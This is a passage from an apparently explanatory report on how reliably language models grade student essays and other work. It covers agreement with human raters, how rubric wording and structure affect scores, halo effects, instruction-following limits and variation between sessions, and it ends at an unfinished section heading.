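Published results vary widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies and found quadratic weighted kappa values from 0.00 to 0.97. Many were below 0.70, a common minimum for using automated scores in real exams. Some researchers reported only their best result and others an average, so part of the variation comes from differences in reporting.

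Two 2026 studies are much more encouraging than the audit. Kim, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*, compared ChatGPT's scores with those of two instructors on 930 written responses from three courses at one institution (prompt writing, Photoshop and AI video). Abualkishik, Turaev and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating ChatGPT for Grading Programming Assignments*, had GPT-4o grade 534 student programs in Python, C++ and Java from three institutions.

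| Study | Work | Criteria | Correlation with human scores | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | Portuguese essays | 5 | 0.47 to 0.56 | +3% to −19% |
| Kim and colleagues | Written course responses | 5 | 0.79 | −1% |
| Abualkishik and colleagues | Computer programs | 2 | 0.90 to 0.92 | −2% to −5% |

The type of work being marked probably explains much of the difference. A program either produces the right output or doesn't, and a model can often work out which from the code. Answers about how to edit a photograph also have a good deal of checkable content, but an argumentative essay has less. The mix of ability doesn't explain the gap between the essays and the programs. A wider mix can raise a correlation, but the human marks were spread slightly more widely for the Portuguese essays, with a standard deviation of about 18 per cent of the scale,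 than for the programs, at 15 to 17 per cent.

The rubrics and prompts also differed. The programming rubric had two criteria, completeness and correctness, each worth half the marks, with descriptions written for that task. The researchers had also tested the prompt on a small pilot set and revised it to match what the teachers expected. Sunkavalli used the exam's official criteria for every topic and didn't tune the prompt to any group of markers.

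The way researchers measure agreement can also make a model's scores look closer to people's than they are. Kim and colleagues report an ICC of 0.763 between ChatGPT and the average of the two instructors, but an average is steadier than either person's scores and so easier to match. Against the instructors separately, ChatGPT's ICC was 0.700 and 0.767, while the instructors' ICC with each other was 0.819. These figures also leave out differences in how strictly each rater scores. That matters little here, since ChatGPT's overall average lay between those of the two instructors. But its average was close to theirs partly because its errors cancelled out, with scores that were too high in the prompt-writing course and too low in the other two.

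ChatGPT and the instructors could still give the same student very different marks. Kim and colleagues calculated limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95 per cent of the differences between two judges. For ChatGPT and the instructors' average, the limits were about four points either way on a 15-point scale. The two instructors differed from each other almost as much, with limits of −3.9 and +2.6. ChatGPT also tended to be harsher on weak responses and more generous to strong ones, which spread its scores out rather than compressing them.

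Kim and colleagues also tested adjusting ChatGPT's scores. For each course, they fitted a straight line to 70 per cent of the responses and applied it to the rest, which reduced ChatGPT's average error from 1.6 points to 1.2. At a cutoff of 12 points, ChatGPT's score and the instructors' average fell on the same side for 68 per cent of the responses before adjustment and 76 per cent after. At a cutoff of 9 points, agreement was already 88 per cent and rose only to 90. The same grader can therefore be fairly dependable at one cutoff and poor at another, depending on how many students score close to it.

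In the programming study, individual marks also differed considerably from the teacher's despite high correlations. On a 100-point scale, the limits of agreement for C++ ran from 18 points below the teacher's mark to 8 above it, and for Java from 17 below to 9 above. The published limits for Python imply that GPT-4o was slightly lenient, which contradicts the averages. Only one teacher graded each program, so we can't tell whether a second teacher would have matched the first any more closely than GPT-4o did.

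A model can score higher than people on a different measure. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared models with the reviewers of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The measure was 1 minus the distance between a judge's score and the other reviewers' average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe model on Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, scored 0.882, while a human reviewer scored 0.835.

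This measure does not correct for chance, and it favours cautious judges. A model that gave every paper a middling score would often come close to the reviewers' average without distinguishing good papers from bad. The researchers also tested the scores against the conference's decisions, with more modest results. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would rate the accepted one higher about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

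Newer models may narrow the gap on essays. Rangel and Davalos also tested four Claude models on 50 of their 1,000 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.748, about the same as the agreement between two human raters, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734. The best open model reached 0.604 on all 1,000 essays. But with only 50 essays, the plausible range for Claude Fable 5.1 is 0.59 to 0.85, so its agreement could be well below the human level or well above it.

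### The limits of human scores

All these comparisons treat human scores as the standard, but some human scores are better than others. Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura (2021) collected the Portuguese essays in *Essay-BR*, along with their scores, from two websites where students submit practice work, then converted the scores to the exam's scale. In the official exam, at least two people mark each essay, and a third marks it if their scores differ by more than 80 points. The collection gives one set of scores per essay and doesn't identify the markers.

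If the websites mark more generously than the exam does, every model in the audit looks more severe than it is, by the same amount. This would not affect the 219-point spread. When Sunkavalli compared each model with the average of all the models instead of with the human scores, neither the spread nor the order changed. But the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks 189 points too low depends on the websites' standard, as do the pass-mark results for the Portuguese essays.

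Random disagreement between people also limits how closely any grader can match them. If two equally reliable raters make independent errors, the highest correlation any grader can have with either of them is the square root of their correlation with each other. On the English set where the raters' correlation was 0.62, the ceiling is 0.79. Experienced readers can agree more closely. In *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers* (2008), two readers' scores correlated at 0.84 and 0.86 on essay tasks from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, which would put the ceiling above 0.9. No such figure exists for the Portuguese essays, so the markers' errors may account for some of the gap between 0.56 and 1.

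The consistency of exam grading depends heavily on the subject. According to *Marking consistency metrics*, a report by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, the probability that a candidate gets the "definitive" grade ranges from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one in English language and literature. Tes, an education magazine, reports that the probability of being within one grade was above 0.95 in every qualification. Ofqual notes that more than one mark may be justified for some answers, so not every departure from the definitive grade is an error.

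When a criterion is vague, trained people may not agree on a score for the model to match. In Kim and colleagues' rubric, the ICC between the two instructors was 0.68 for logical flow but −0.04 for "Quality", which means they agreed no better than chance on the latter. A teacher can find such criteria by having a colleague mark the anchor essays separately. If they can't agree on what counts as a 3 for argument, the rubric needs clearer wording before the teacher adjusts the grader.

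People can also agree with one another for doubtful reasons. In Rangel and Davalos's data, human scores correlated at 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. A formula that used only word count, with 100 scored essays to set the boundaries between levels, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.688, higher than any of the 18 open models. Combining length with the average score of the three best models raised kappa to 0.758, slightly above the agreement between human raters.

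Longer essays may have been better, since students with more to say write more, or the raters may have been rewarding length itself. The scores alone don't show which. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to decide anything important. Otherwise, a builder who adjusts a grader until it reproduces past marks could end up with one that prefers long essays regardless of the rubric.

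## Which features of the rubric and instructions move the scores?

Even small changes to a rubric can change the scores a model gives the same work. Rewording the rubric, adding marked examples and scoring each criterion separately have all changed scores, though the size and direction of the change often depend on the model. In nearly all the studies below, researchers again called the models directly, and none tested a rubric in a knowledge file.

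### Rewording without changing the meaning

A teacher who picks a model because it marks leniently would like it to stay lenient after a rewrite of the rubric. Sunkavalli tested this by having 11 of the audit's models score some of the essays again with a paraphrased rubric. The test compared the models' order of severity under the two wordings, using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

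Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the invented example with five essays, the teacher gave 9, 12, 14, 16 and 19, and the erratic grader gave 12, 9, 14, 19 and 16. The erratic grader reverses two of the ten pairs of essays, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. The severe grader has a tau of 1 because severity doesn't affect tau, just as it doesn't affect correlation.

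In Portuguese, Kendall's tau between the models' severity rankings before and after the paraphrase was 0.89, so only about three of the 55 pairs of models swapped order. In English, tau was 0.56, well below the minimum of 0.8 that Sunkavalli had set, and about 12 pairs swapped. The English test seems to have used essays on which nine of the 11 models already gave marks within 7 per cent of the scale of each other, so small shifts were enough to reorder them. Even so, a ranking of models by severity may change when the rubric is reworded.

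Changing the structure had a larger effect. When the models gave each Portuguese essay one overall score instead of five skill scores, some became harsher and others more lenient. The largest shift was 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or about 140 points out of 1,000.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a prompt changes individual verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they gave five models five wordings of each judging prompt. Repeated runs of one fixed prompt agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, average kappa fell to between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on what the models had to judge. People given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The models were most consistent when they judged whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, and least consistent when they judged the overall "quality" of a reply in a conversation.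 Rewording seems to affect verdicts less when the criterion is concrete.

Rating scales are especially sensitive to how the prompt is worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) had 25 models judge 880 items under two wordings, then subtracted the disagreement that appeared when a model read the same prompt twice. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the loss on the one task with a 1-to-5 scale was roughly three times the next largest.

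The numbering of the scale also affects the scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the level descriptions but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. In 30 of 35 combinations of model and test, agreement was more than two percentage points lower than when the model scored the same work again with the original rubric. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 matched its original score 74 per cent of the time with the same rubric and 59 per cent of the time with the reversed one. A teacher in Germany, where 1 is the top mark, should therefore test a grader on the scale it will use.

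A more tightly fixed scoring procedure may make scores less sensitive to how the rubric is worded and ordered. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that turns the rubric into a locked scoring specification and adjusts the scores afterwards. With this system, GPT-4o mini's agreement with people stayed fairly stable when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the rubric. Agreement tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text.

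### Adding examples and context

Builders usually edit a rubric to improve it, not just to reword it. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested whether common edits make GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B agree more with human raters.

One task was to score three sets of American school essays from the 2012 competition that also supplied the audit's English essays. People had already scored these essays as a whole and on four or five criteria, such as organisation and word choice. The other task was to judge 250 responses by language models to 50 instructions. Three experts had rated each response from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about whether it met each requirement.

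The researchers presented the criteria in three ways: all in one request, each in its own request, or each in its own request with three marked examples (one high, one medium and one low) and more of the background that human raters receive. The table shows Kendall's tau with the human scores. The essay figures are averages over 13 criteria, calculated from the published results.

| Task and model | All criteria in one request | One request per criterion | Separate requests, examples and context |
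|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Essays, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Yes/no questions, GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Yes/no questions, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Examples and context helped GPT-4o on all 13 essay criteria. Llama gained from separate requests instead, and examples and context significantly worsened its agreement on three criteria. Examples and context had little effect on the yes/no questions, perhaps because each instruction had its own questions, so the examples never showed an answer to the question the model had to answer.

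More examples were not clearly better. For whole-essay scores, cutting the original rubrics' 10 to 18 examples to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.44 to 0.39 on one set and changed it by less than 0.02 in the other five comparisons.

The order of the criteria may also affect the scores, but the evidence is weak. On two essay sets, when one request combined several criteria, agreement fell from the first to the third, then partly recovered. The third criterion was language, and agreement on it was also lowest when it was judged in its own request, so language was probably just harder to judge.

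Huynh and colleagues found no consistent advantage in splitting an overall judgement into criteria. They added examples and context together, so we can't tell which helped GPT-4o. Because tau measures only ranking, not severity, the study also doesn't show whether any edit made the models harsher. A teacher who adds examples should compare both the average marks and the ranking before and after.

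### Halo and separate scoring

Halo is hard to measure because good essays tend to be good in several ways at once, so high scores for both argument and evidence may be a sign of either halo or a good essay. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is the difference between the actual score and the prediction.

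Suppose the prediction for two history essays is 3 on every criterion. The grader gives one essay 4 for both argument and evidence, and the other 2 for both. The residuals are +1 on both criteria for the first essay and −1 on both for the second. If the residuals rise and fall together like this across many essays, something besides overall quality links the scores, and halo is a likely cause.

When six of the cheaper models scored all five skills in one call, the median correlation between residuals was 0.31. Scoring each skill in a separate call cut the median to 0.16 on the same 125 essays, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. Sunkavalli added this test after registering the main study. It measured only halo, the tendency for a judgment of one skill to affect the scores for others, and not whether the scores came closer to people's.

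Human raters also show halo, and on two sets of English essays they showed more of it than models did. The models' median residual correlation was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two trained raters, and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison suggested the opposite, but it used different essays for the models and the people, so Sunkavalli considers the question open.

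Whether separate scoring makes a model more accurate depends on the model, though it should help if halo is the main source of error. The University of Zurich's *Quantitative Analysis* compared scoring criteria together and separately on university exams in subjects including finance and political science. Larger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could handle all the criteria at once. Smaller ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, often returned the wrong number of scores or gave inconsistent reasons, but GPT-4o mini did well when it assessed one criterion at a time. The page gives no figures for the difference. The prompts for single criteria also included the scores for the previous ones, so an early impression could still influence later scores.

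Newer models show little overall benefit from scoring each criterion separately. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared this method with reading the whole rubric at once, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of work that people had judged. Only four of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference. Reading the whole rubric at once was better in two and worse in two, and only the two improvements remained significant after the study's main correction for multiple comparisons.

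Both gains were on essays by learners of English. With the whole rubric, Luna exactly matched the human score 20 per cent of the time instead of 14, and Gemini 36 per cent instead of 30. Luna also scored less severely, at 1.05 levels below the human scores instead of 1.28, which may explain much of its gain. But Luna's accuracy on cohesion fell from 45 to 33 per cent.

Separate scoring is therefore most useful when the individual scores matter, for example if the teacher wants to tell a student that the argument is strong but the evidence is thin. For a pass or fail based on the total, the teacher should test both methods on essays that have already been marked. Separate scoring is awkward in a packaged assistant, which normally gives all the scores in one reply. Asking for them in four successive messages leaves the earlier scores in the context, as in Zurich. To copy the audit's method,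 the teacher would need a new session for each criterion on each essay, or 120 sessions for a class of 30.

### How many instructions a model can follow

Adding a rule to the instructions can make a model less likely to follow the others. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, such as including a certain word or writing a set number of paragraphs. A program checked every rule, and the table shows the percentage of essays that broke none.

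| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Adding rules inevitably lowers the share of perfect essays, because each rule is another chance to fail. If Claude Sonnet 5 had kept following each rule as reliably as it did with ten, and its errors were independent, about 77 per cent of its essays would have been perfect with 40 rules and 60 per cent with 80. The actual figures were 24 per cent and zero, so the model must also have become worse at following individual rules.

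The layout of the rules made little difference for four of the models, but it mattered for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 40 rules, its compliance with individual rules was 18 percentage points lower when they were in continuous prose than in a plain list, and tables also caused problems. Many rubrics are tables, so a builder who uses a long one should also test it as a plain list.

These figures don't directly give a limit for graders. The history rubric has 24 level descriptions, but only one per criterion applies to any essay. Twenty yes/no questions, each answered with a quotation and a reason in a fixed format, would be closer to Eliav's test. But realistic instructions can be harder to follow than word lists. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews AgentIF, a test that used instructions from real applications. Even the best model fully followed fewer than 30 per cent of them.

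Rules about the form of the answer can also interfere with the judgement. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment that combined such rules with other tasks. Compliance with the rules fell by 2 to 21 per cent, and by up to half for requirements about the end of the answer, where a grader usually puts the total and the verdict. For one model, a rule about form cut accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93 to 27 per cent. Builders therefore have reason to question every rule about tone, headings or length that doesn't affect the mark.

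Asking a model whether answers follow their instructions is not a reliable test. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) kept the tasks the same and varied only the number of instructions. According to Kutomanov, when there were ten instructions, a model judge found that 66 per cent of the answers followed all of them, while a program found that 21 per cent did. The history teacher can check by hand whether 20 replies each contain four whole-number scores, four reasons and a correct total.

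### A procedure written into the instructions

Instructions can also set out how the model should reach a verdict. In *Reliability by Design*, Mikaeili Barouq describes a system built at the University of Calgary to assess essays for English Language Arts 30–1, an Alberta course with a provincial exam. The system contains the official scoring guide word for word, without extra criteria or numerical weights. For each criterion, it must quote or point to evidence in the essay before it judges.

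The system then decides the overall level through a series of gates instead of adding up scores. If the guide treats a weakness as incompatible with a higher level, the essay can't reach that level, however good the rest of it is. A gate requiring at least 1 on every criterion would fail the history essay that passes with 5, 5, 2 and 0. Gates, unlike a simple total, let a builder state which weaknesses a student can't make up for elsewhere.

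Mikaeili Barouq tested the system on 15 published sample essays, running each one ten times. It matched the official level in 140 of the 150 decisions (93.3 per cent) and never changed its verdict on an essay. However, repeated runs of the same essay are not independent tests. If the verdicts never changed, all ten mismatches must come from one essay, so the system matched the official level on 14 of the 15 essays. The paper nevertheless refers to "several boundary cases", which is hard to reconcile with perfect stability.

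Fifteen essays are too few to establish much. If they were a random sample, a result of 14 out of 15 would be compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from 68 per cent to nearly 100. A system that was right only 80 per cent of the time would get at least 14 right in about one test in six.

Alberta publishes these essays to illustrate its standards, so they are probably easier to place than a random sample of students' work. The essays and their official commentaries had also been public for some time, so the model may have learned from them in training. The paper doesn't name the model or compare the procedure with a simpler prompt. It shows that such a procedure can work on clear examples, but not that the evidence requirement or the gates improved the verdicts.

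### Rewriting a vague criterion

Many rubrics need clearer criteria before they need a more elaborate procedure. *GIM* (2026), a test of AI models, uses criteria that are clear, cover one thing each, have a checkable answer and don't depend on one another. Suppose the history rubric awards 3 for a "good" argument, 4 for a "strong" one and 5 for an "excellent" one. The teacher could replace this scale with five questions worth a point each:

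1. Does the introduction answer the essay question directly?
2. Does every main paragraph make a claim that supports that answer?
3. Does the essay explain how at least two pieces of evidence support its claims?
4. Does it describe at least one competing explanation?
5. Does it give a reason for preferring its own answer to that explanation?

With yes/no questions, a colleague could check each answer against the essay, and a student who scores 3 would know what was missing. The score may also be more repeatable. But the questions don't measure quite the same thing as the original criterion.

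Suppose one student argues that the English Civil War was about money and dismisses religion in one sentence because "wars are expensive". The essay can earn all five points if the rest is competent. Another student shows that religious and financial disputes made each other worse, but reaches this answer only in the conclusion. That essay fails question 1. It may also fail questions 4 and 5, because it combines the competing explanations instead of choosing between them. It would then score 2, although most historians would probably prefer it to the first.

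The questions also give equal weight to stating a thesis and defending it, and an essay that barely passes a question earns as much as one that answers it brilliantly. Questions 4 and 5 overlap, since an essay that describes no competing explanation fails both. The teacher could combine them, but would then have only four points to award. One compromise is to use questions for the basics and keep a short graded scale for the strength of the argument.

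Putting all the yes/no questions in one request can also affect the scores. When Huynh and colleagues did this, both models answered "yes" too readily. Newer models may be less prone to this, and the teacher can check by including a few essays that clearly fail some of the questions.

People who are new to writing rubrics may need help to spot vague levels. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that assesses a draft rubric against a rubric for rubrics and suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, it produced better rubrics than simpler forms of feedback did. A language model scored the rubrics, although the researchers had checked its scoring against human experts. The paper also cites evidence that people add, split and revise criteria as they see more work. The teacher should therefore mark a varied batch by hand, including at least one good essay that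 doesn't follow the usual plan, before settling the questions.

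## Does the same work get the same score in a new session?

A grader often gives the same essay a slightly different score in a new session, even when the rubric, the files and the model haven't changed. Figures from Sunkavalli's audit of 12 models imply that two runs on the same essay usually give scores within about 2.4 points of each other on a 20-point scale. Verdicts on narrow yes/no questions are almost perfectly consistent, but broad judgements of quality vary much more. Averaging scores from several sessions reduces this variation but doesn't remove any bias. Most of this evidence again comes from models called directly rather than from custom assistants.

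### Why scores vary when nothing has changed

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. The temperature setting controls how much chance the less likely tokens get. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to:

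p^(1/T)

Suppose the history grader is about to write the evidence score for an essay on the boundary between two levels. The probabilities are invented.

| Evidence score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 0% |

At temperature 1, two sessions would give this essay the same evidence score 46 per cent of the time. At 0.5, they would agree 65 per cent of the time. At 0, the software always takes the likeliest token. Agreement depends as much on the essay as on the temperature. If an essay cites nothing, the model may give a score of 0 a 99.9 per cent probability, and that score will hardly ever change between sessions.

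A grader's scores can vary more when it writes its reasons first, because each word of the reasons is also a random draw. One session may open with "The essay cites several sources" and another with "The essay relies on few sources". The rest of the response depends on that opening, so the two sessions may end in different scores.

According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, services that run models for customers still give varying answers at temperature 0, even though that setting should remove this variation. This happens because computers keep only a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first.

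A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks first, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. From then on, two answers to the same prompt may diverge. According to *LLM-42* (2026), only the grouping of the calculations matters, not the content of the other requests.

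Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that changing server load is the main reason for the variation, and that it affects nearly all such services, whatever chips they use. A post on OpenAI's forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, summarises Thinking Machines' test, in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. After the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 answers were the same.

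Most of these differences do not change the verdict. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), a model answered test questions and a program marked the answers. Restarting the server changed 24.6 per cent of the texts, but only 3.0 per cent of the final answers and 1.4 per cent of the marks. A total out of 20 has more ways to change than these marks, which were either right or wrong.

### What the builder can control

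The builder of a packaged assistant has less control over this variation than a developer who calls a model from a program:

| Cause of variation | Developer | Builder of a packaged assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Can often lower the temperature | Usually has no such setting |
| Batching on the server | Can prevent it by running a model on suitable software | Has no control |
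| Different searches of the attached files | Can send the same text every time | Can put the rubric in the instructions |
| Earlier messages | Can send each essay separately | Can start a new session for each essay |

OpenAI doesn't list a temperature setting among the parts of a custom GPT, and even developers can't always choose a temperature. Some reasoning models can't be set to temperature 0, according to *M-GATE* (2026). Some services let a developer fix the "seed", the number that starts the sequence of random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed makes the draws repeatable but doesn't prevent differences caused by batching.

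Companies could keep batching from affecting anyone's answers, but *LLM-42* notes that current serving systems apply this protection to every request or to none. Most users don't need exactly repeatable answers, so someone building a grader shouldn't expect that protection from a general chat product.

File searches are another source of variation in custom assistants, and studies that call models directly leave them out. The assistant also picks its search words at random, so two sessions could retrieve different passages of a long handbook and apply different rules.

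Lowering the temperature, for users who can set it, makes verdicts more consistent, but the size of the effect depends on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which verdicts flipped between trials from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1 mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one it flipped half the time.

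Sunkavalli ran the main audit at temperature 0.7 and then had the models score some of the essays again at 0. Random word choice accounted for 38 to 100 per cent of the variance between runs, depending on the model, and for 44 to 61 per cent in the mid-priced and premium models. Removing half the variance narrows the gap between two runs by only about 30 per cent, because the gap is proportional to the square root of the variance.

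Temperature seems to have little effect on the standard a model applies. In the audit, no model's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000 between the two settings. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-V3.2 marking structured physics questions. With the correct solution in the prompt, the model's average error stayed at about 11 per cent at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Individual marks could still have changed without affecting that average.

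### How often verdicts repeat

Published figures for repeatability range from poor to nearly perfect. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports figures near the bottom of that range. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times on each of three tasks, at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the models read two chatbots' conversations with a user and decided which was better or called a tie. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3 per cent of cases.

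How closely scores matched between runs depended heavily on the model and the criterion. When the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.79 for Qwen 3 and 0.33 for Llama 3.1. On another set of summaries, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 repeated their scores well for coherence and consistency but poorly for fluency. Vague or difficult questions may explain much of the variation between runs. In the conversation task, people agreed with one another at an alpha of only 0.48, lower than Qwen 3's agreement with itself (0.56). Haldar and Hockenmaier had no data on how often people would repeat their own verdicts.

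Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) tested much narrower judgements in *SWE Atlas*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers to questions about software five times each, using 510 yes/no criteria. A criterion might be whether the answer shows that a database lets two contacts share an email address. Software engineers wrote the criteria, and the researchers dropped any that at least two of three reviewers found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The model gave the same verdict all five times on 506 of the 510 criteria (99.2 per cent).

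A long list of criteria gives rare changes more chances to affect the total. The four unstable criteria could have affected between one and four of the 30 answers, so 87 to 97 per cent of the answers kept the same set of verdicts. That is still very good, and the kappa of 0.98 between runs shows that the consistency didn't come from always saying yes. In a separate check on 200 verdicts, the model also agreed closely with people (kappa 0.88).

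Scores on a 100-point scale can vary a good deal even at temperature 0. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compare pictures of tables with computer-made copies and score each copy from 0 to 100. The model scored each of 312 copies three times and gave 214 of them (68.6 per cent) the same score every time. The highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 2.6 points across all 312 copies, and by about 8 points among the 98 whose scores varied. The largest gap was 25 points. Requests went through more than one of Google's serving systems, which may have contributed to the variation, though Kim couldn't confirm it.

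*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) used the same scale with two small models on a local computer and got much steadier scores. Each model judged 300 short answers three times. Llama 3 8B gave 97.3 per cent of the answers the same score all three times, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3 per cent.

| Study | Judgement | Runs | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a narrow criterion | 5 | 99.2% |
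| Tiwari | Score of 0 to 100 for a short answer | 3 | 92.3% and 97.3% |
| Kim | Score of 0 to 100 for a copy of a table | 3 | 68.6% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Better of two conversations, or a tie | 3 | 61.3% for the best model |

No single feature explains the order. A 100-point scale leaves plenty of room for scores to differ, yet those from Tiwari's models hardly did. Temperature can't be the whole explanation either, because Kim's model ran at 0 and its rankings still changed considerably from one run to the next. The most likely common factor is how often the judge has to make a close decision. A narrow criterion usually has one answer that is clearly more likely, while two decent conversations may leave the model nearly undecided. Kim's model was often ranking almost identical successive versions of the same table. Tiwari's models may also have been more consistent because they ran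 locally, presumably without sharing a busy server with other users.

Two studies described earlier tested something closer to a packaged assistant. The custom GPT that marked Turkish stories scored them consistently, but those stories had deliberate and fairly obvious flaws. Ordinary ChatGPT with a detailed rubric was much less consistent on the Chilean students' real quiz answers. That result is probably a better guide to what a teacher can expect.

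### How far apart two sessions can be

For a teacher, the size of a change matters more than how often one occurs. Sunkavalli's audit gives the best figures for essays, because each model scored every Portuguese essay repeatedly. The audit measures repeatability with a coefficient called dependability, written φ (phi):

φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + replication variance / k)

Here k is the number of runs averaged. The essay variance comes from differences between essays on the same topic, and the replication variance from differences between runs of the same model on the same essay. Averaged over the 12 models, the essay variance was 13,716 and the replication variance was 1,877. A single run therefore has a φ of 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877), or 0.88, and an average of three runs has a φ of 0.96.

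The square root of the variance, 1,877, gives a standard deviation of 43.3 points out of 1,000. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and about 95 per cent of differences fall within 1.96 of these standard deviations of zero. Multiplying 1.96 by √2 gives 2.77, which Rony, Tan and Arsovski (2025), in *Educational justice*, use to calculate what they call the repeatability coefficient. Here it is 2.77 × 43.3, or 120 points. The last column below gives the result on the history course's scale.

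| Runs in each average | φ | Largest likely gap between two averages, out of 1,000 | The same gap out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 120 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 69 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 54 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 38 | 0.8 |

An essay that scores 13 in one session could easily score 11 in the next and fail. Most gaps are smaller. If the differences follow a normal distribution, half of all pairs of runs differ by 41 points or less, or about 0.8 out of 20. Kim's results suggest that in practice there may instead be many identical scores and a few large jumps.

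These averages cover models that differ considerably. The audit calculates φ using each model's own replication variance, which varied about sixfold across models. Nine of the 12 models reached a φ of 0.80 with one run, and the other three, all from Amazon, needed two. Those three had a φ below 0.80 with one run, which implies a likely gap of more than 160 points between single runs, or over 3 points out of 20.

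Like the ICC, φ depends on how much the essays differ. In a class whose essays varied half as widely, φ for a single run would drop to 0.65, although the gap in points would stay the same. Rony and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch. They had six older models score 26 student essays five times each, and GPT-4 had the second-smallest repeatability coefficient, 12.6 points, but an ICC of only about 0.5, compared with about 0.75 for GPT-4o. It therefore helps a teacher to look at the gap in points before relying on φ or the ICC.

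Measuring repeatability takes one extra round of marking. Suppose the teacher runs 20 essays through the history grader twice, in a new session each time. Eleven totals stay the same, seven change by one point and two change by two. The squared changes add up to 15. Dividing by 40, twice the number of essays, gives a replication variance of 0.375, so the standard deviation is 0.61 and the repeatability coefficient is 1.7 points. Asking for a second score in the same chat wouldn't work, because the first score would be part of the model's input for the second.

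### Why repetition does not cure bias

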